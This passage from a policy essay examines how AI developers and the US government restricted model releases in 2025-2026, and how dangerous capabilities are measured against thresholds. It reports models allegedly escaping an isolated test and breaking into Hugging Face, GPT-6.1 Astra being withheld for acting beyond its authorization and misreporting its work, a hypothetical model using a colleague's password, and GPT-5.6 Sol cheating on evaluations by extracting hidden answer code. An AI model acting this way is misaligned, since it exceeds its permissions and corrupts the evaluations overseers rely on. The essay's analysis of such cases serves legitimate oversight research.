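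Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court, and it negotiated. The grounds for a lawsuit are narrower because the Export Control Reform Act, which the letter relied on, exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, more than 100 American companies and agencies. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks, and Fable returned the next day. Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export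 Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

During those 18 days Anthropic built a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. The early access may matter more than the filter, which added very little to public safety if the technique offered as little as Anthropic claims.

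### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its own new model ready in the same weeks. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller versions to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the models and the launch plans.

OpenAI's published threshold didn't require it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical level for cybersecurity, but conceded that a benchmark can't cover every way of using a model.

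Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had approved the partners, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners. OpenAI didn't name them, so outsiders couldn't compare the companies that had access with those that didn't.

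The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said that Lutnick took part, along with the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, and that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The administration approved a broad release, which OpenAI began on 9 July, after 13 days.

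| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Order with criminal and civil penalties, three days after launch | Request before launch |
| Published criteria | None. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June | None |
| Who could appeal | Anthropic could seek a licence or sue; a customer did sue | There was no order to appeal against, and excluded customers had no set procedure |
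| How it ended | Controls withdrawn after 18 days of negotiation | Approval after 13 days of testing and talks |

### Whether arbitrariness fell or moved

The Fable order raises the same question as selling Dunlin while holding back Plover. If Anthropic's tests are right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything that Fable did in the Amazon report, yet the government forced Fable off the market and left GPT-5.5 on sale. The government may have had a sound reason, since bypassing Fable's filters might give users access to abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. But it didn't publicly explain why it treated the two models differently, so nobody outside the government could test its reasoning.

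Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* made a similar complaint while the order was in force. The government hadn't said what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, or whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

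The GPT-5.6 request weakens that suspicion a little, because the government restricted Anthropic's main rival only two weeks later. The government may simply have learned from the Fable affair that intervening is easier before hundreds of millions of people have a product. But it threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a polite request to OpenAI, and it explained neither choice.

Outside control reduced one risk, because someone other than the seller examined GPT-5.6 before general release. But it seems mostly to have moved the arbitrariness from the company to the government. OpenAI at least had a published threshold and announced which side of it Sol was on. The government did not disclose its standard and could delay a release by weeks, so companies and customers had less information to plan with than before.

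Anthropic has since proposed a way to fill part of the gap, a scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two and perhaps high on the third, since it consisted of a fairly ordinary request. The outline doesn't include weights for the four scores or a total at which a model should be taken off the market. If the companies decide those too, they will again be setting the threshold for their own models.

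### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can also judge a company's conduct after the fact. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

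The case is at an early stage, and Bonta's claims are allegations. He claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that its promises about safety and security are deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He counts 80 known incidents. His office also says that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

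OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with the attorney general, and that it will continue to do so.

CBS News names two legal claims, public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. None of the three reports mentions SB 53. If the suit doesn't rely on SB 53, older law may give a published safety promise more force than the new statute does, since losing the profits from a practice could cost a company far more than $1 million. A cautious company lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safer to promise less.

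The break-in also happened during testing, so a check that starts shortly before a release, such as the American vetting arrangement, might not have caught it.

### Objections to government control

OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 as a temporary step but said it didn't want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. According to TechCentral, Altman said on X that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

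OpenAI earns money from broad access, so it would probably say this anyway. But people with less to gain also support the point about defenders. The Record reports that more than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the Fable order. CEPA, a policy institute, concluded that a measure designed to stop attackers had hurt defenders. Twenty unnamed partners with early use of a model that finds software flaws also have an advantage over every competitor not on the list.

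Government review took 13 and 18 days in these two cases, and a filter can easily take longer to build. The executive order caps early access at 30 days. Critics also object that government review is slow, but that objection applies better to an open-ended process. When the government took Fable offline, it gave no date for the model's return, and a customer that had built a product on it couldn't know whether to wait or rebuild.

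Political favour is a harder objection to dismiss. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and couldn't easily risk a quarrel with a government able to switch off its products. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz said that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. If the choice of negotiator makes a difference, the outcome doesn't depend only on the model. Quartz reports that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing whether the government should take an equity stake in OpenAI. A government that owned shares would have revenue at stake in the releases it approves, which is the conflict of interest that outside control was supposed to remove.

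Governments may also lack the expertise. If the government did approve Fable before launch, it reversed itself within days because of a report from a private company. Its order demanded a nationality check that Anthropic could not carry out. On the other hand, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The government can hire more testers, but for now it accepts staff and computing power from the companies it evaluates, which makes it hard to be independent of them.

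Several critics of the June order want to replace it with a stronger legal process. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration bypassed its own voluntary framework ten days after adopting it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

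An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create an agency for this purpose. The government would bear the burden of proof. A restriction would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and it would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Companies could appeal restrictions in court. Under this law, officials could probably still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but they would have had to show an independent reviewer what the bypass could do.

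The proposal addresses the complaints about hidden reasons and missing appeals better than the complaint about expertise, because the agency would need people who can validate a finding within days. It would also need a standard for how much danger justifies a restriction. If that standard came from the National Security Agency's classified benchmark, companies would have a right to appeal restrictions but couldn't see the standard used to impose them.

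## What release decisions have rested on in practice

The American government published no criteria when it restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Developers have been restricting their own models since at least 2019 and have usually explained their decisions better. Readers can use those explanations to examine whether a published threshold required each decision.

### GPT-2, before anyone had thresholds

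In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It released the weights of a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

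No AI company had published a threshold that could have required any of this, and the first safety framework was more than four years away. In May OpenAI listed some of the factors it was weighing, including how easy each size of model was to use, how soon others might publish something similar, signs of misuse, and demand for good uses. It gave no figures for them. This is close to the discretion with published criteria and reasons that Davis wanted from parole boards. Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's decision, but they couldn't have predicted in February that it would release the full model in November.

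By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, and two researchers from Brown University had already published a replica. Either fact was a fair reason to release the full model. Some researchers had suspected from the start that OpenAI's caution was partly publicity, and OpenAI could not prove them wrong.

### Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, which requires stronger protection of the model's weights and better defences against people who want help with weapons. Anthropic calls the approach "defense in depth", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Any single layer of protection may fail, but the layers together should stop most attempts. One layer uses additional AI systems to scan conversations for dangerous material.

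Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it was. Its policy at the time required the safeguards in either case.

The choice of default matters when test results conflict. Suppose the threshold for Plover is breaking into two servers out of ten, and it breaks into one in the first round of tests and three in the second. If the rule applies only once a crossing is proven, the directors can order a third round and hope for a result below the threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, they already have to build the filter.

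OpenAI made two similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI released both with added safeguards.

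OpenAI's framework specified what had to follow from a High rating, but the rating itself was a judgement by OpenAI's leadership. Outsiders could read the test results in the system cards, but not the discussion that led to the rating. So even these decisions, which followed a published rule, involved some discretion.

None of the three thresholds kept a model off the market. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that the company could influence the industry for the better by showing that it could constrain itself without an economic loss. Opus 4 was a fairly easy test of this, since Anthropic could sell the model as soon as the safeguards were working.

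### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general availability, mainly because of its cyber abilities, which none of the thresholds in its policy covered. A footnote in the system card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Consistent with this, Anthropic judged in its risk assessment that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have remained low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it had released the model to everyone. It also judged the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

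The footnote excludes only one document, and Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's SB 53. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats having two documents as a sign that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real". But in the card's account of the decision, Anthropic gives the test findings as the reason for the limited release and cites no rule from either document.

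The dates show how the restriction worked:

- On 24 February Anthropic made an early version available for internal use.
- On 7 April, six weeks later, it published the system card and announced the limited release.
- On 9 June, after another nine weeks, it put Fable 5 on general sale.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, so the model's abilities were no less dangerous by June. The cyber safeguards had become stronger, and Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later gave this as the reason for the release's timing.

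In effect, Anthropic followed an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky recommends, without having published one. If a model can break into major software by itself, only selected users get access to it until the filters are good enough. Anthropic said in April that it was developing safeguards for its next general-access models, so outsiders could guess what it was waiting for, but they couldn't tell how good the safeguards had to be.

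Amodei gave his account in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He described the decision as one of nine that had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. That is plausible, but he was defending his company against a critic, and nobody can observe the sales Anthropic would have made otherwise.

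Constantin also notes that, by Anthropic's account, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting flaws. Z.ai announced its plans for that model's weights in August. If Anthropic's comparison is right, defenders had roughly four months from April before another company had a model nearly as good at this, and Anthropic couldn't have given them more time by holding Mythos back longer.

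Anthropic also left a small gap in its stated reasons when it wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities. There may have been no other reason, but a company that was also short of computing capacity could have written the same sentence, and outsiders couldn't have told the difference.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, released in June, and that it changed course after criticism, within two days of the launch. Customers with access to the model could therefore sometimes get less than its full ability without knowing why. A company's public explanation of a release may not cover every limit it places on the model.

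### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It called this a preliminary assessment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company had begun imposing stricter security measures during Astra's development, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the weights. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

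On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The company began rolling it out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model that crosses its Critical threshold once the company's leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

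The threshold restricted some internal work and some of the model's abilities, but it didn't stop the release. Even so, it is the best example so far of what supporters of published thresholds hope for. The rule existed beforehand, and anyone who had read it could see in August that OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards if it confirmed the rating. Power companies had nearly four weeks' notice that a model of this kind might be coming.

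It was harder to check whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework sets no numerical standard for them. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. Such evaluations can confirm that a model is dangerous, but they don't determine how much of the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

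### Two models held back in September

OpenAI's next decision concerned a different danger, a model's tendency to ignore its instructions, for which the framework had no threshold. In August Sam Altman had told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization and on how it reported its work to the user. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain describing a trade-off with laziness. The model was better than earlier models at continuing a task when it ran into difficulties.

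Training a model to be more persistent can stop it from being lazy but also encourage it to be overeager. For example, a model asked to repair a web shop might find that it lacks permission to open the customer database. A lazy model would give up and leave the shop broken, while an overeager one would find another employee's password and use it.

Jain's explanation is useful, but it doesn't give outsiders enough information to check the decision, because "bar" could mean two things. OpenAI might have fixed a figure months earlier, such as no more than one unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks, in which case it applied an unpublished rule, like the company with the internal manual. Or managers might have looked at the results and felt uneasy, which would make it a case-by-case decision.

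OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra. To see whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, outsiders would need their results on the same tests of whether a model stays within what it is authorized to do. Holding back the newer model would be reasonable if it did worse than Astra on those tests, and odd if it did better.

Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The "safety concerns" in the headline could mean that Argon had reached one of Google's Critical Capability Levels, that it had set off an early alert, or that managers had other worries. Google may also give trusted testers a model before the full assessment, so it could restrict access before deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold. The restriction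 alone therefore doesn't show whether a published threshold required it.

### Anthropic's three delays in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on people's choices. One of these is whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The essay appeared on 30 November and announced several delays, which are easy to confuse:

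- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

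Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the first two delays but wrongly applies the six weeks to the release. The six-week delay was to pretraining, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also treats the pretraining and release delays as separate decisions, and dates the change in pretraining from November to January. Of the three delays, only the release pause directly determined what customers could buy, and Amodei did not say how long it would last.

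Amodei described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is something like a threshold for safeguards that rises as models become more capable. But he didn't put a number on the standard or name the models, so customers couldn't work out when the pause should end. He also appealed to what Anthropic believes, without naming a published capability threshold that required the pause.

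He said the training delay was proactive and didn't follow a security incident or a credible concern about one. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100 toward that work. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing environments to protect the most sensitive weights. These are Anthropic's figures, and many of the 18,000 issues could be trivial. Still, moving that many technical staff would cost a lot if the aim were only publicity.

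The essay also introduced a fixed rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that the company regards this as an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for much more capable models under a future law, according to Business Today. But an evaluator inside the company could check whether Anthropic had waited 14 days much more easily than they could decide whether a classifier is good enough.

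### Eleven decisions

The table lists these decisions alongside the two government restrictions. It labels a decision public if whoever made it announced it and gave reasons, and partly hidden if those reasons refer to an unpublished standard.

| Decision | What happened | Role of a published threshold | Rule or case, public or hidden | What outsiders could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published the weights in stages | None existed | Case, public | How much misuse would have stopped the next stage |
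| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | General availability with stricter safeguards | Triggered safeguards | Rule, public | The detailed list of weapons-related abilities |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Release to customers with safeguards | Triggered safeguards | Rule, public | How leadership settled on High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Release to customers with safeguards | Triggered safeguards | Rule, public | How leadership settled on High |
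| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited release | Did not require it | Case, public | How good the filters had to be |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order; Anthropic switched both off | Did not require it | Case, hidden | The government's standard and evidence |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limited release at the government's request | Did not require it | Case, hidden | The government's standard and the partners' names |
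| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Release with restricted cyber abilities | Triggered safeguards | Rule, public | What made the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the public release | None cited | Case or unpublished rule, partly hidden | Where the bar was |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Limited release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Pause in general release | None cited | Case or unpublished rule, partly hidden | The models and the standard for filters |

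Anthropic's other two November delays are not in the table, because one concerned use by its own staff and the other concerned training. The remaining eleven decisions divide like this:

| | Published threshold | Developer's separate judgement | Government's judgement | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards added and model released | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release staged, limited, paused or stopped | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

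Published thresholds triggered safeguards in four cases, but none is known to have stopped a release. Six restrictions on release rested on a separate judgement. Developers imposed four of the six, including the restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra and the November pause, where the company may have followed an unpublished internal rule.

Reclassifying the doubtful cases changes the counts only slightly. If the Argon decision turned out to rest on a critical level, thresholds would account for one of the seven restrictions. If Astra's limited cyber access were also counted as a restricted release, they would account for two of eight. Adding Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights would raise the number of separate judgements to seven.

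Newman and colleagues warned in June 2025 that models had begun to approach the companies' thresholds and that people would have to learn to refuse some releases. Companies have since refused or restricted several releases, mostly over dangers missing from their lists of thresholds, such as cyberattacks in Anthropic's case and unauthorised actions in OpenAI's. On this record, companies have used case-by-case judgement more often to fill gaps in their published rules than to replace those rules.

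METR treats conditions for halting deployment as an element of a safety framework separate from capability thresholds. No developer is known to have invoked such a condition in any of the eleven cases. The conditions could still be useful, since they generally apply when a model develops a dangerous capability before safeguards are ready, and a company that prepares in time never has to use them.

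### The decisions that leave no trace

Thresholds may have stopped releases without the public knowing. Suppose Plover's company plans a June launch but doesn't announce it. Plover crosses the threshold, the filter isn't ready, and the directors wait until August. The public sees only a release with safeguards, so the table would list the threshold as having triggered safeguards, even though it also stopped the release for two months. The same could have happened with Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

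Some case-by-case decisions have probably never been made public, since the known ones have sometimes come out late or through the press. CBS News notes that The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't clear that OpenAI meant to announce it. Anthropic's staff had used a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the system card.

The selection also favours case-by-case judgement because a list of restrictions includes only the occasions when managers were cautious. When managers review a worrying model and release it anyway, the release looks like any other launch. Suppose they judge ten doubtful models, hold back three and release seven, two of which they should have held back. The list would show three careful decisions and neither mistake. The many Chinese models released without any safety disclosure may include such cases,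 and so may many American ones.

Even for the known decisions, the stated motives come from the companies. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. A delay can improve a company's reputation for safety but also lose it customers, and outsiders can see at most the net effect.

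Amodei is fairly open about how responsible practices benefit Anthropic. When recruits join because of one, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, because those companies then become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. If he is right, restraint brings in staff and some business. It can still be sincere, but a list of the decisions that set the company back leaves out these benefits.

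Anthropic had also been a listed company for only 11 days when he announced the delays. Shareholders might punish a company for postponing products, which would make the announcement more credible, or they might value its reputation for care. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell these cases apart. Transluce's planned work on release decisions at OpenAI may give them a better view of one company.

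## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured against a line

In three of the four cases where a published threshold triggered safeguards, the developer had established only that its model might be over the threshold. A threshold limits a company's discretion only if two competent testers would agree that a model has crossed it. If they could reasonably disagree, whoever chooses the test can strongly influence the result. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted outsiders to be able to verify a crossing, but they generally agreed that the limits of current tests make crossings hard to determine.

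### From a sentence to a score

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can test that directly. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it tried to get from this sentence to an answer. One of its tests went like this:

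1. Choose a proxy task. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The threshold is about less qualified people making a weapon, so both the people and the task differ from it.
2. Turn the result into a score. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.
3. Choose a pass mark. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, against 6.6 for those using the earlier model Opus 4.6.
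4. Weigh the score against the other evidence.

The fourth step was difficult because the other evidence supported the opposite conclusion. On two long virology tasks with a pass mark of 0.80, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91, so the two models fell on opposite sides of the mark on the first task despite nearly equal scores. Experts who probed Mythos Preview gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness to an attacker, which was the mark for a meaningful signal. Testers could conclude that the model had or hadn't crossed the threshold, depending on whether they trusted the long tasks or the written instructions.

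Companies also choose what to compare a model against. Anthropic measures a model's help against the tools available in 2023 and OpenAI against those available in 2021, so the same model can provide more uplift by OpenAI's measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also criticises company thresholds for often leaving the attacker's skill unclear. If Plover doubles a novice's chance of a break-in from 2% to 4%, as in the earlier example, but raises an expert's from 40% to 70%, the tester has to know which attacker's gain to measure against the threshold.

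Testers who agree on the task may still disagree on the score. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring the same 2,160 attempts at ordinary customer-service tasks. The benchmark's built-in scoring and an AI judge agreed on 48.8% to 68.3% of attempts, depending on the type of task and the model. The low figure is about how often two coin tosses would match. When the AI judge scored the same attempts twice, its scores matched 98.2% of the time. A scoring method can therefore be very repeatable and still disagree with another reasonable one.

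### Ten attempts at a network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

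Suppose a framework set its threshold at finishing this attack half the time. (No developer is known to use this one.) Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over thousands of attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval, meaning the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 in 10 it runs from about 26% to 88%. Both ranges include 50%, so the decision depends on how the tester reads the threshold:

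| The model has crossed if... | First version, 3 of 10 | Later version, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| its score is at least 50% | No | Yes |
| its whole interval is above 50% | No | No |
| its interval is not wholly below 50% | Yes | Yes |

All three readings are defensible, and a framework that gives only the figure of 50% doesn't specify which one applies. These attempts also don't show for certain that the later version is better at this attack. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The later version also finished AISI's second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of an improvement because no model had finished it before.

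More attempts would help, but a model that succeeds 60% of the time needs a little over 100 before its interval is likely to lie entirely above 50%, and even then only if its score is close to 60%. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 100 attempts could use ten billion.

The tester also has to decide what counts as success. The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, so it would pass a 50% threshold for steps completed but not one for attacks finished. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, exactly half. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI counts one of its own attack simulations as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass that test 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of the time.

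Repeated failures in a test don't rule out a dangerous capability. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ is 0.049. So a tester who sees no successes in 20 attempts can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate of roughly one in seven. That rate may be high enough for a criminal who can run the model all week.

Repeating one task also has limits, because it measures performance on that task more precisely without making the task more realistic. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser and found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, so the score may overstate how well the model would do in real attacks.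 The score may also understate what the model can do, because AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Finally, the tester may have the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that some outside tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. In cyber tests the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who disagreed over whether Anthropic had exaggerated were therefore partly discussing different versions.

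### The same model under different conditions

Testing conditions can move a result across a threshold even when evaluators test the right model. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

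METR normally counts attempts with cheating as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. If a framework had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

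It isn't obvious which method a threshold should use. If a model steals the answer, that is little evidence about whether it can do research, but decent evidence that it can break into things. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement based instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion seems reasonable.

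A model's score depends just as much on the software around it. In one of Anthropic's research tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard software, just short of the lower threshold, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version of that software, above both thresholds.

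A larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. It doesn't test for anything dangerous, but it shows the effect clearly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark reports two best scores for the same model, published on the same day in September:

- 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write
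- 99.9% with a set-up that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations

With its reasoning effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one shows how models from different companies compare under equal conditions. The other shows how well Astra does with the features its developer built for it. For a capability threshold, the second measurement matters more, since an attacker will use whatever works. But a relative rule like DeepSeek's also needs equal conditions, or it will rank the set-ups instead of the models. Journalists made this mistake at Astra's launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from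 a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet's own coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard set-up.

### Testing people instead of models

A threshold for uplift concerns what a person can do with a model, so the most direct evidence comes from giving the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual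 safety filters.

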